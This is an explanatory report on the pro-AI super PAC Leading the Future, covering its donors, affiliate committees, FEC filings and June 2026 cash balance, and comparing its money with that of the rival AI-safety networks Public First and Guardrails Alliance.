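# Leading the Future's $31.5 Million: The Pro-AI Super PAC's July 2026 Filing and What Became of the Money

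## What Leading the Future is and how super PACs report their money

Leading the Future is an American super PAC that spends money to help candidates who favor fast AI development and light regulation, and to defeat candidates who want stricter rules. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Leading the Future registered on August 15, 2025 with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the US agency that publishes campaign finance reports and enforces the federal rules, and announced its launch eleven days later. It targeted the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, in which voters chose the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. At the end of June 2026 it still held about $31.5 million, which is the $31M in the headline of Axios' *Pro-AI super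 PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

### Founders, leaders and donors

The group grew out of talks between Collin McCune, head of government affairs at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Chris Lehane, head of global affairs at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Two political consultants run it, Republican Zac Moffatt and Democrat Josh Vlasto. Moffatt founded the campaign firm Targeted Victory and, according to Fortune (2025), was once a digital director for Mitt Romney's campaign. Vlasto was press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York. He had also been a spokesman since 2023 for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Moore (2025), in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook*, treated Leading the Future as a copy of Fairshake.

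Leading the Future said in its launch announcement that it had initial commitments of more than $100 million (Georgia CEO, *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership*, 2025). It named as supporters Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investor Ron Conway, Joe Lonsdale (a co-founder of the data company Palantir) and the AI search company Perplexity. It planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio and go national in 2026.

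Nearly all the money that has actually arrived came from four people. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a spending tracker by the researcher and industry critic Molly White, has these as the largest gifts to the network:

| Donor | Gifts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz | $12.5 million on August 22, 2025; $12.5 million on February 11, 2026 | $25 million |
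| Ben Horowitz, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz | $12.5 million on August 22, 2025; $12.5 million on February 11, 2026 | $25 million |
| Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI | $12.5 million on September 12, 2025 | $12.5 million |
| Anna Brockman | $12.5 million on September 12, 2025 | $12.5 million |
| Ron Conway, founder of the investment firm SV Angel | $500,000 on October 21, 2025 | $500,000 |

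The group said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), but the 2025 gifts in the table add up to $50.5 million. Unpaid pledges probably explain much of the gap. Andreessen and Horowitz paid their second $25 million in February 2026, and the Brockmans had promised $50 million and paid half. The remaining $25 million or so may be other pledges or gifts to the network's nonprofit arm, but no public record confirms this.

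The Brockmans' second $25 million now looks unlikely to come. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, cited a New York Times report that Greg Brockman was backing out after an intense backlash. He had told staff that the super PAC was "so much of a distraction", according to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, reported from internal Slack messages that much of the pressure came from inside OpenAI. By July, seven OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, an opposing super PAC that supports candidates who want tighter safety rules, according to Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*.

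Hashim and Irwin (2026) noted in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future reported no new donations for July to September 2026, so it relied on money it already had during those months. Conway, a major Democratic donor, said through an aide that he regretted giving. Moore recalled that Conway broke with Fairshake in 2024, to which he had also given $500,000, because it bought $12 million of ads for the Republican challenger to a Democratic senator.

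### What it wants, and the case against it

The group's central aim is a single federal framework for AI that would displace state rules. Under a doctrine called preemption, federal law can override state law where Congress has validly legislated. Congress has passed no general AI statute, so states such as California and New York have written their own AI laws.

Leading the Future argues that a company cannot sensibly build one product to follow fifty sets of rules, and that delay is harmful because China is building the same technology. In its launch announcement, the group promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or "enable China to gain global AI superiority", and the people who support them. It also pointed to the hundreds of billions of dollars a year going into AI infrastructure and to the growth it expects for working people. Vlasto told CNBC that Congress should act "now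 and urgently" because the technology is young but spreading fast. He said the group does not oppose state laws as such.

Support for the federal framework depends on what it would contain. A national law with strong safeguards and a bare ban on state rules would both give companies a single set of rules, but people who could accept the strong law oppose the bare ban. Early attempts resembled the ban. In the summer of 2025, Senator Ted Cruz proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip it out of a budget bill. A second attempt, through that year's defense bill, also failed. Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* describes both attempts and argues that, without federal rules, state laws are people's only protection against harms that already exist, such as chatbots that worsen mental health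 crises.

By mid-2026 the two sides were closer on federal preemption of state AI laws than their advertising suggested. Brad Carson heads Public First Action, the nonprofit at the center of the rival network that favors AI safeguards. He told CNBC that if Washington produced a comprehensive federal approach, preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order". A draft bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years, but a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). So the dispute is now over how much federal regulation states should get in exchange for giving up their own.

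Leading the Future has also changed its position, at least publicly. It came to endorse New York's RAISE Act, which makes large AI developers publish safety information and report serious incidents, and its nonprofit arm endorsed an Illinois safety bill, SB 315. They gave up little by doing so, because Governor Kathy Hochul had already obtained weaker reporting duties and smaller penalties in the New York law, and the Illinois bill had already passed the legislature.

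Other critics object to the money more than to the policy. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies and a few of their leaders before the midterms and argues that such sums drown out ordinary voters. The nonprofit wants fuller disclosure, stricter enforcement and eventually to overturn the law that allows unlimited spending. Its total includes money from Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, which has funded the other side of the AI debate, so the objection applies to both networks. Molly White argued more narrowly in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* that one junior member of Congress will hardly change AI law, but that spending heavily to defeat one candidate warns every other candidate who is thinking of taking up the issue.

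The White House, which also wanted preemption, was annoyed for a different reason. In October 2025 a person "familiar with Trump's thinking" told NBC News that it was a "slap in the face" for AI companies to fund an operation that would help elect Democrats and whose co-leader had worked for Schumer. Popular Information took the group's first two television ads, which promoted a Republican and attacked a Democrat, as a sign that the warning was working. Two ads are weak evidence, and the network later supported Democrats as well. There was also a plan for a rival $100 million pro-Trump AI effort, the Innovation Council, but Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found that it had stayed out of the primaries.

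### The five bodies of the network

Leading the Future spends partly in its own name and partly through affiliates. The network has five parts:

- Leading the Future, the lead super PAC, takes in most of the money and passes some of it on.
- Think Big, a super PAC, supports Democrats whom the network likes and opposes Democrats who want stricter oversight.
- American Mission, a super PAC, does the corresponding work among Republicans.
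- Building the Future, a super PAC that began advertising only in mid-October 2026, backs candidates who favor data centers.
- Build American AI, a nonprofit, campaigns on AI policy and does not have to say who pays for it.

The split by party lets the same donors appeal to Democratic and Republican voters with opposing messages. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) compares two of the ads. Think Big's ad for Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, praised him because he "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's political movement. An ad for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, called him a "MAGA warrior".

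Build American AI works under different rules because it is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit named after a section of the tax code. Such a group may do some political work as long as politics is not its main purpose, and it does not have to name its donors publicly. Political spending whose original donors the public cannot see is called dark money. FEC's *Other filers* explains that groups that are not political committees may still have to file disclosures when they pay for certain election messages. But a campaign that praises AI and mentions no candidate generally falls outside those rules. A 501(c)(4) can also give to a super PAC, which then lists the nonprofit as the donor without naming the nonprofit's own donors.

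### OpenAI and its president

Greg and Anna Brockman are on the public record as individual donors to Leading the Future, which headlines have often described as backed by OpenAI. In OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on June 1, the company said that it had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign and had no employee-funded committee of its own. It called the Brockmans' support personal, and said that it neither directs Leading the Future nor has "visibility into their operations". "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views," it wrote. The Brockmans' other giving is consistent with a personal political program. Gizmodo reported that they gave another $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump.

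OpenAI is less separate from the network than the statement implies. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Lehane, who is still an OpenAI executive, was one of the people who advised on setting up the network. People in AI policy circles also believed he had picked Vlasto to help lead it, and neither organization denied this when asked. In a May 2026 text message, Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, named OpenAI as one of four entities that funded his project. He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say", though they dealt with Moffatt and Vlasto rather than with him.

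Both organizations contradicted him. A spokesman for Leading the Future told Transformer that no part of the network had ever received money from OpenAI and that only Moffatt and Vlasto made its decisions. OpenAI said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had given to Build American AI, and that Lehane had been consulted at the start but had no current role. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, called OpenAI's account "outright lies".

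That seems stronger than the evidence allows. The super PACs' public donor list supports OpenAI's account. Outsiders cannot check the nonprofit's donors, and Leamer may have been treating Brockman and his company as the same thing, as many people do. The tracker similarly credits Andreessen Horowitz with the $50 million that its two founders gave. Transformer also noted that the network spoke more favorably about state laws soon after OpenAI changed its own position on them. OpenAI could have influenced the network, or both could have been responding to the same polls. The record does establish that a senior OpenAI executive helped at the founding and that OpenAI's president and his wife together gave about a third of the money the super PAC has raised.

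### Why the sums have no limit

Federal law limits what one person may give directly to a candidate to $3,500 per election in the 2026 cycle. Contributions to super PACs have no such limit because of two court decisions in 2010. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court held that the government may not stop corporations and unions from spending independently on elections, reasoning that spending done independently of a candidate does not corrupt the candidate. Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court held on the same reasoning that the government may not limit contributions to groups that only spend independently. The FEC adapted its rules that summer, and super PACs followed. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* uses their more exact name, independent-expenditure-only committees.

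Super PACs must therefore spend independently of candidates and parties. An independent expenditure pays for a message that expressly urges people to vote for or against a named candidate, and is made without coordinating with a campaign. The FEC's archived page *Super PACs and Other Independent Expenditure Filers* states that a group may not make one "at the request or suggestion of" a candidate or a party. A super PAC also may not give money to candidates, parties or the ordinary committees that fund them, according to the law-firm guide at Political Law Briefing.

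Super PACs also may not accept money from foreign nationals, federal contractors, national banks or federally chartered corporations, according to the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*. Other political committees may give to them without limit, so Leading the Future could lawfully send $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission.

### Periodic reports and spending notices

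A super PAC reports its money to the FEC in two ways, on different schedules. The first is a periodic report, filed on Form 3X, which covers its receipts, payments and balance. The report must name everyone who has given more than $200 in the year, and it states the committee's cash on hand, the money it holds on the last day of the period. In an election year, a committee on the quarterly schedule files by the fifteenth of the month after each quarter. Leading the Future was on that schedule in 2026, so its report for April to June was due on July 15. A committee must also file a report after the general election and may have to file one before it. ISPolitical's *Understanding FEC Filing Deadlines* gives December 3, 2026 as the deadline for the post-election report.

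In years without a federal general election, super PACs on the quarterly schedule file only two reports, so their donors can go undisclosed for months. Andreessen and Horowitz first gave in August 2025, and the super PAC did not have to report their gifts until the end of January 2026.

The spending notice is much faster and covers much less. It tells the FEC which candidate an independent expenditure supported or opposed, how much it cost and whom the committee paid. It gives no balance and no list of the super PAC's donors. The deadlines in FEC's *Independent expenditures* depend on how near the election is:

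- From January 1 through the 20th day before an election, a committee must file within 48 hours once its spending on that race reaches $10,000.
- After that, and until 24 hours before election day, it must file within 24 hours once the spending reaches $1,000.

The reporting deadline is counted from the day the public first sees the message, regardless of when the super PAC pays for it. Spending for a candidate and spending against that candidate's opponent count toward the same threshold, but primary and general election spending are counted separately. For example, a super PAC that had spent nothing else on a House race in 2026 would owe no notice for a $5,000 mailing sent out on October 10, but if the mailing went out on October 20, it would owe one by the end of the next day.

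Because of this difference in timing, a super PAC's spending can become public before the source of its money does. In mid-October, Hashim and Irwin found that Building the Future had reported no donations through September 30 but had just spent $400,000 supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. The spending was visible within days. They inferred that the money had come in after the quarter closed, so the October report did not show its source.

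Adding the two kinds of filing together can count independent expenditures twice, because a committee reports each one again in its next Form 3X. Spending notices don't include transfers between committees, salaries or gifts to a nonprofit, so Leading the Future's two $10 million transfers appear only in its periodic report.

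## What the July 2026 filing showed

Leading the Future held about $31.5 million on June 30, 2026, down from $51.1 million three months earlier. Almost all of the drop came from transfers to two affiliates rather than spending on voters. The super PAC sent $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission during the quarter, Axios reported from the July filing. The $31.5 million doesn't include the affiliates' own money, and the network had raised much more in total.

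Other figures for the network's money in 2026 run as high as $140 million. Most of them are compatible, and differ because they cover different committees or because some count money received and others count money promised. Readers can check this against the filings with simple arithmetic.

### Checking a balance

On the summary page of every Form 3X, cash at the start of the period plus receipts minus payments equals cash at the end. The closing figure in one report should also be the opening figure in the next. Readers can use these checks to catch a wrong number in a news story, but not a payment that the committee described misleadingly.

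The report for January to March 2026 is a good one to practice on because it has so few entries. In Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed on April 15, the sum is:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash on January 1 | $39,271,171.77 |
| Plus receipts | $25,225,222.23 |
| Minus payments | $13,351,523.72 |
| Cash on March 31 | $51,144,870.28 |

Nearly all the receipts came from a $25 million gift made on February 11 by a16z Capital Management, a company belonging to Andreessen Horowitz. The other $225,222.23 was interest from the super PAC's bank.

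The donor list has three entries for Andreessen Horowitz's February gift: $25 million from the firm, $12.5 million from Ben Horowitz and $12.5 million from Marc Andreessen. These add up to $50 million, but the committee received only $25 million. When a partnership gives, the committee also lists each partner's share, and the form's total counts the money once. The firm's first $25 million, given in August 2025, was reported the same way. Some sources therefore credit Andreessen Horowitz with $50 million, while others credit its two founders. The filings support both descriptions, which refer to the same money.

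Leading the Future paid Think Big and American Mission $5 million each on February 24, and paid American Mission Florida, a state-level committee, $3 million on March 4. The remaining $351,523.72 in payments went to running costs. About $279,000 of that went to Prusik Partners, a company in Henderson, Nevada, for consulting and legal fees, and most of the rest paid for insurance and compliance work. The super PAC reported no debts.

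Leading the Future reported zero on the form's line for transfers to affiliated committees. But it reported the $10 million for Think Big and American Mission on the next line, for contributions to other political committees, and the Florida money further down, under "other disbursements".

The line for independent expenditures is also zero, as it was in the report for 2025. Through March, Leading the Future reported no spending of its own for or against any federal candidate. Its affiliates did that spending, and this seems to have continued. Think Big, American Mission and Building the Future account for practically all of the $37.6 million in independent expenditures in Citation Needed's later tally of the network. Leading the Future mostly raises money, holds it, and passes it on. A large balance there is a reserve that, in practice, has been used to reach federal voters only after a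 transfer to another committee.

### From March to June

Subtracting the two $10 million transfers from the March balance leaves $31,144,870.28. The super PAC closed June with $31.5 million, about $0.4 million more, so its other receipts in the second quarter must have exceeded its other payments by roughly that amount. The $0.4 million figure is derived from the two balances and the transfers and does not appear in the July report.

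| | Aug. 15 to Dec. 31, 2025 | Jan. to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash at start | $0 | $39.27 million | $51.14 million |
| Sent to Think Big and American Mission | $10 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| Everything else, receipts minus payments | +$49.27 million | +$21.87 million | about +$0.4 million (derived) |
| Cash at end | $39.27 million | $51.14 million | about $31.5 million |

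It looks as if no large donor gave to Leading the Future in April, May or June. A copy of Citation Needed's page that includes spending from after mid-October still puts total contributions to the super PAC at $75.1 million, exactly what it had received by the end of March. The net figure alone would also fit receipts of $10.4 million and payments of $10 million, but the unchanged total makes a quarter with almost no activity much more likely.

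It's less clear where the extra $0.4 million came from. Over the winter the bank paid about 2 percent annual interest. On a balance between $31 million and $51 million, that would bring in $160,000 to $260,000 a quarter, too little to explain the extra money even if the super PAC had no running costs. A vendor refund, a better interest rate or a gift missing from the tracker could each explain the difference. The sum is too small to affect the main finding, that the super PAC took in little new money and sent $20 million to its affiliates.

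Between December and the end of June, Leading the Future gave Think Big and American Mission $20 million each, a total of $40 million, which was more than it kept.

### A $15 million claim about 2025

Leading the Future's first *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed on January 30, covers the period from the super PAC's registration on August 15, 2025 to the end of that year. It lists receipts of $50,310,579.36 and payments of $11,039,407.59. The receipts were $25 million from a16z Capital Management, $25 million from Greg and Anna Brockman, $100,000 from Perplexity and about $211,000 in interest.

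The Washington news outlet NOTUS (2026) reported that Leading the Future gave "$5 million each" to Think Big, American Mission and the nonprofit Build American AI. That can't be right, because those gifts would total $15 million and the super PAC paid out only $11.04 million in all. It started with nothing, so its payments must equal its receipts minus the $39.3 million it had left at the end of the year, a figure NOTUS gives in the same article.

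The itemized payments show that Think Big and American Mission each received $5 million on December 15, and that Build American AI received $500,000 on October 9, a tenth of the reported amount. The nonprofit may have received more from other sources, but not from Leading the Future. The correction matters because the super PAC's reports are one of the few places where the public can see money going into the nonprofit.

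Leading the Future named Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale among its main donors for 2025, but neither appears in its own list of receipts. Its affiliates' reports show that Conway gave $500,000 to Think Big and that Lonsdale's company, Lonsdale Enterprises, gave $250,000 to American Mission.

### Why the announced totals are higher

The network also announced totals outside its filings. In January, it said that it had raised $125 million in 2025 and entered 2026 with $70 million in cash, according to NOTUS. By April, the announced total was more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*.

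The filed figures are far lower. Leading the Future received $75.5 million, including interest, from its launch through March 2026. By then, outside donors had given the network's three super PACs about $75.9 million: $75.1 million to Leading the Future, $500,000 to Think Big and $250,000 to American Mission. Citation Needed reports a higher combined figure, $80.8 million, but it seems to count $5 million twice, once when donors gave it to Leading the Future and again when Leading the Future passed it to Think Big.

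Part of the gap exists because the announcements covered nonprofit groups as well as super PACs, but that probably doesn't explain all of it. By the network's own January figures, it had received $125 million and still had $70 million, which would mean it had spent $55 million in less than five months. The three super PACs together had spent less than $2 million outside the network, so Build American AI and any other nonprofit arm would have needed to spend more than $50 million between them by New Year. That is hard to believe of a group that had only just started.

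The $125 million more likely included unpaid pledges. By the end of 2025, outside donors had given the three super PACs about $50.9 million. Adding the second $25 million each from Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans brings the total to about $101 million, which leaves $24 million unexplained.

There is a similar gap between the $70 million in cash the network announced and the cash in the filings. At the end of the year, Leading the Future had $39.3 million, Think Big nearly $5.4 million and American Mission about $5 million, for a total of just under $50 million. Cash in the bank can't include pledges, so if the $70 million was accurate, about $20 million was in accounts that do not appear in these three filings.

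The two remainders are fairly consistent. The nonprofit side could have raised about $24 million during 2025, spent about $4 million and kept the rest. State-level committees could also have held some of the money. The federal filings can't confirm this reconstruction. A nonprofit's annual return to the Internal Revenue Service shows the total it raised, but is filed long after the period it covers.

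The April announcement of "more than $140 million" also suggests that the network was counting pledges. Leading the Future alone received $25 million in the first quarter. If the $125 million announced in January had all been in hand, the new total would have been at least $150 million, and a group that wanted to look formidable would presumably have said so. The lower figure makes more sense if the January total already included at least part of the February gift.

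Others then repeated the announced totals as if the money had already been received. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026), about a complaint the group filed in May, says the network raised "over $125 million" from a handful of wealthy investors. Outside donors had given the network's super PACs about $50 million less than that. The complaint concerns how the affiliates reported their payments and does not depend on the $125 million figure.

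If the announced totals did include the Brockmans' full promise, they are now probably too high by $25 million.

### The balance in October

Most of the committees' next reports were due in mid-October and covered activity through September 30. Reports filed shortly before the election covered activity through October 14. The network had reported $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by the news site The Intercept.

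The October figure is higher than the $31.5 million in the July filing, but it covers the whole network, while the July figure covers only Leading the Future. The July figure leaves out whatever Think Big and American Mission still had from the $40 million they had received. The network's total in June must therefore have been higher than $31.5 million, and it probably fell over the summer, when Leading the Future took in no new donations.

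Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), a page in the publication's campaign finance tracker, has the clearest figures for an affiliate. By October 14, Think Big had raised $25.03 million, including $24.5 million from Leading the Future. It had spent $23.09 million and had $1.94 million left. Leading the Future had sent $20 million by the end of June, so it must have sent the other $4.5 million between July 1 and October 14.

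Think Big had spent $23.09 million by mid-October, but its reported independent expenditures total only $18.79 million, even when counted through December 1. At least $4.3 million must have gone to something else, possibly overhead, polling or gifts to other groups.

The Think Big figures also allow an estimate of how the $34 million was divided. Leading the Future began July with $31.5 million and sent at least $4.5 million to Think Big, so without new donations it would have had at most about $27 million. Think Big had less than $2 million. American Mission would then have held at least $5 million, and more if Leading the Future also sent it money over the summer. This estimate assumes that the $34 million covers only these super PACs and dates from about mid-October.

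Building the Future had spent $2.51 million supporting Darline Graham by December 1, according to Transformer's *Building the Future* (2026). That money most likely came from Leading the Future, since it has funded the other affiliates. If so, the $2.51 million is part of the same reserve and should not be added to the network's total.

Hashim and Irwin wrote in mid-October that Leading the Future was "in dire straits". That fairly describes its fundraising, but the network still had $34 million with less than three weeks left before the election, enough to buy a great deal of advertising. It was spending slowly, however. By October 26 it had put $7.4 million into general election races, according to Bot Mutiny. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) described that spending as modest and found that it went mostly to safe seats.

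It's possible to make a rough estimate of what remained after the vote. Outside donors gave the super PACs about $75.9 million, and Leading the Future earned at least $0.4 million in interest. The known payments out of the network's federal super PACs are:

- $37.6 million in independent expenditures
- $4.3 million or more in other spending by Think Big
- $3 million to the Florida committee
- $0.9 million in Leading the Future's running costs through March
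- $0.5 million to Build American AI

Subtracting these leaves about $30 million. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because the list leaves out American Mission's overhead and Leading the Future's running costs after March. It could be higher if new donors gave after September. The $0 that Citation Needed shows for the network's remaining cash may just be a blank field, since it conflicts with the October balances and with the spending recorded on the same page. Readers can check the estimate against the post-election reports, which are due on December 3 and cover October 15 to November 23.

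### What a cash balance leaves out

Leading the Future had about $64 million for nearly two weeks in February 2026, after the a16z gift arrived and before the transfers went out. That was probably its highest balance, but the year-end report shows only $39.3 million and the March report only $51.1 million. Readers have to work out the peak from the dates of the payments.

The $31.5 million balance also does not show what Leading the Future intended to do with the money. In July, Axios suggested that the biggest spending by AI groups might still lie ahead. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said that its resources would help it build "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". Both statements were reasonable given the balance, but the super PAC did not have to spend the money by November and could keep it for the next Congress or the 2028 elections.

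Filings also omit pledges, which makes it hard to judge how much money a group can call on. Neither the second $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz nor the second $25 million from the Brockmans appeared in the year-end report. One arrived six weeks later, and the other apparently never will. The January cash balance therefore understated the network's resources, while the announced total overstated them.

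New gifts were also still possible after the July report. Leading the Future had so few donors that one check the size of the February gift could have nearly doubled its July balance. Rival campaigns had to plan for that possibility until election day, though the super PAC's reports through September show no such check.

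## How the sum compared with other groups' money

At the end of June 2026, Leading the Future held more than twelve times as much money as four rival super PACs combined. Its lead was much smaller in money raised, and smaller again in money spent. Axios reported these balances from the July filings:

| Super PAC | Role | Cash on June 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Lead super PAC of the pro-AI network | $31.5 million |
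| Jobs and Democracy | Public First network, backs Democrats | about $1.3 million |
| Public First | Public First network, works with both parties | about $494,000 |
| Guardrails Alliance | Separate group backed by tech workers | nearly $400,000 |
| Defending Our Values | Public First network, backs Republicans | nearly $315,000 |

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, lead the Public First network, which began in 2025 in response to Leading the Future. Its structure is similar, with a lead super PAC, an affiliate for each party and a nonprofit, Public First Action. Leading the Future's big donors gave to its super PAC, which built up a reserve, but most of Public First's money goes to the nonprofit first, and its super PACs spend what they receive soon after they get it. The Public First super PACs' combined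 balance of $2.1 million was therefore a poor measure of what the network could spend.

### The money behind the Public First super PACs

Between April and June, Jobs and Democracy received nearly $10 million from Public First Action and $3.3 million from the Public First super PAC. It finished the quarter with $1.3 million left because it had spent heavily on Alex Bores's primary in New York.

The nonprofit had given Jobs and Democracy $15.4 million by September 30, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026). It had also given $7.9 million to the Republican affiliate, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026), and $1 million to the lead super PAC, for a total of $24.3 million. The three super PACs reported raising a combined $34.1 million, but the donor lists in Transformer's *Public First* (2026) and its companion pages show that about $4.4 million of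 that was money the lead super PAC had passed to the other two. Without the double counting, they had received about $29.7 million, more than four-fifths of it from the nonprofit, which does not have to name its donors.

Public First Action does not report a balance to the FEC, so the best public clue to its resources is its own announcement. On June 30 the group said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). This is a fundraising total rather than cash on hand, and no filing confirms it. But if the nonprofit still had two-fifths of that money on June 30, it held as much as Leading the Future did that day.

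Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, is the nonprofit's only publicly known large donor. It gave $20 million in February 2026. On July 21, a week after the filing deadline, Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million. Three weeks earlier, a person familiar with the matter had told Axios that the company had given nothing since February, so the second gift probably brought the announced total above $100 million, unless the June figure already included a pledge of that money.

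Anthropic gave both sums on the condition that the group not use them to influence any candidate's election. In the spring, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* concluded from this that at least $5.5 million the nonprofit had raised must have come from unnamed donors. By September, the same reasoning applied to all $24.3 million it had passed to its super PACs. The condition matters less than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for public education about AI, other donors' gifts can go to elections. Anthropic's money may also help the nonprofit comply with the rule that politics not be its main purpose.

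Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC in May, and the group was free to spend it on campaigns, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Five other Anthropic employees brought the staff total to about $3.15 million of the super PAC's $4.9 million. Citation Needed's *Public First* calls the whole network "funded chiefly by" Anthropic. That description fits the lead super PAC if "Anthropic" means the company's staff, but the company's first gift was at most a quarter of the $80 million that the nonprofit announced in June.

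### What Anthropic and the group want from AI law

When Anthropic made its first gift to Public First Action, it listed the policies they both supported (Anthropic, 2026). Both wanted developers of the most powerful models to tell the public more about how they manage risks. They also supported export controls on AI chips to keep the United States ahead of its authoritarian adversaries, and narrow rules on the most immediate dangers, which Anthropic identified as AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. They favored a federal framework but opposed overriding state laws unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards.

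By July Anthropic was asking for more regulation. It wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient" given how fast the strongest models were improving, and cited its model Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. It wanted the law to require leading developers to test models that could cause catastrophic harm, submit the results to independent evaluators and maintain strong security. It also wanted governments to be able to fine companies and, in the worst cases, slow or block a model's deployment. These proposals go well beyond New York's RAISE Act, which Leading the Future has come to accept.

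Critics quoted by Citation Needed suspect that Anthropic is promoting rules that would help its own business. Anthropic replies that such rules mean more scrutiny of companies like itself, and that transparency requirements should apply only to developers of the most powerful models, not to small firms. The reply is reasonable for testing and disclosure rules, which would cost Anthropic money, though they would also cost a newcomer trying to catch up. The suspicion is more plausible for export controls, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

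### Guardrails Alliance and the donors who reacted

The June balance was an even worse guide to the funding of Guardrails Alliance, which had only just launched. By mid-October, its super PAC and 501(c)(4) had raised a combined $11.7 million, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). Democratic organizers founded the group, which campaigns for workers' rights as well as AI safety rules. Its executive director, Shaunna Thomas, argues that Republican leaders are at odds with most Americans on AI and that Democrats should take up the issue "boldly". Public First, by contrast, spends on both parties. Guardrails Alliance opposes some Democrats, and others in the party warn that this could help elect Republicans who are less willing to regulate AI.

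Leading the Future's reserve may have drawn donations to its opponents. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he began giving to AI-related races after seeing the super PAC's early fundraising. He worried that politicians would keep quiet for fear of "a very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity". Public First Action's organizers also credited their June surge to a backlash against pro-AI spending. They have an obvious interest in that explanation, but it matches what other donors told Curi.

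### How the ranking changes with the measure

A balance leaves out money already spent, and a total of independent expenditures leaves out whatever is still in the bank. Leading the Future's network leads the Public First network on every measure, but by very different margins:

| Measure | Leading the Future network | Public First network | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super PAC cash, June 30 | $31.5 million (lead super PAC only) | $2.1 million | 15 to 1 |
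| Super PAC receipts through September, without internal transfers | $75.9 million | $29.7 million (including money from the nonprofit) | 2.6 to 1 |
| Announced totals, including nonprofits | more than $140 million in April | more than $80 million in June | 1.8 to 1 |
| Independent expenditures, through early December | $37.6 million | $26.4 million | 1.4 to 1 |

The announced totals are the least reliable figures in the table. Leading the Future's total probably includes $25 million that the Brockmans have not paid, and Public First Action's was announced before Anthropic's second gift. Without the unpaid money, Leading the Future's total would be about $115 million. With the second gift, Public First Action's would be about $100 million.

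The June balances correctly indicated that the pro-AI side had more left to spend, but it then spent far less than fifteen times as much as Public First on races. A July version of Citation Needed's *Networks* put independent expenditures at $24.7 million for the Leading the Future network and $20.8 million for Public First. Subtracting those figures from the later totals leaves about $12.9 million and $5.6 million for the rest of the campaign, a ratio of 2.3 to 1.

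The same July page listed $51.2 million as "remaining" for Leading the Future's network and $0 for Public First. The tracker seems to have calculated these figures, which are not bank balances, by subtracting spending from the donations it had counted. It had counted only $9.2 million for Public First because it left out most of the nonprofit's transfers. By that count, Public First had spent more than twice what it raised.

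The order reverses when the comparison includes every group that spent on the AI issue. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) used Transformer's tracker to add up independent expenditures through November 6. She found $44.4 million from super PACs in the AI safety and "AI populist" camps (the latter includes Guardrails Alliance) and $27.9 million from the pro-industry side. Her industry figure is almost $10 million below Citation Needed's $37.6 million for Leading the Future's network. The cause is unclear, though later spending is unlikely to explain the gap because the election was already over. The opponents spent more with either figure. Roughly $18 million of their total came from groups outside the Public First network, so comparing only the two main networks leaves out much of the opposition's spending.

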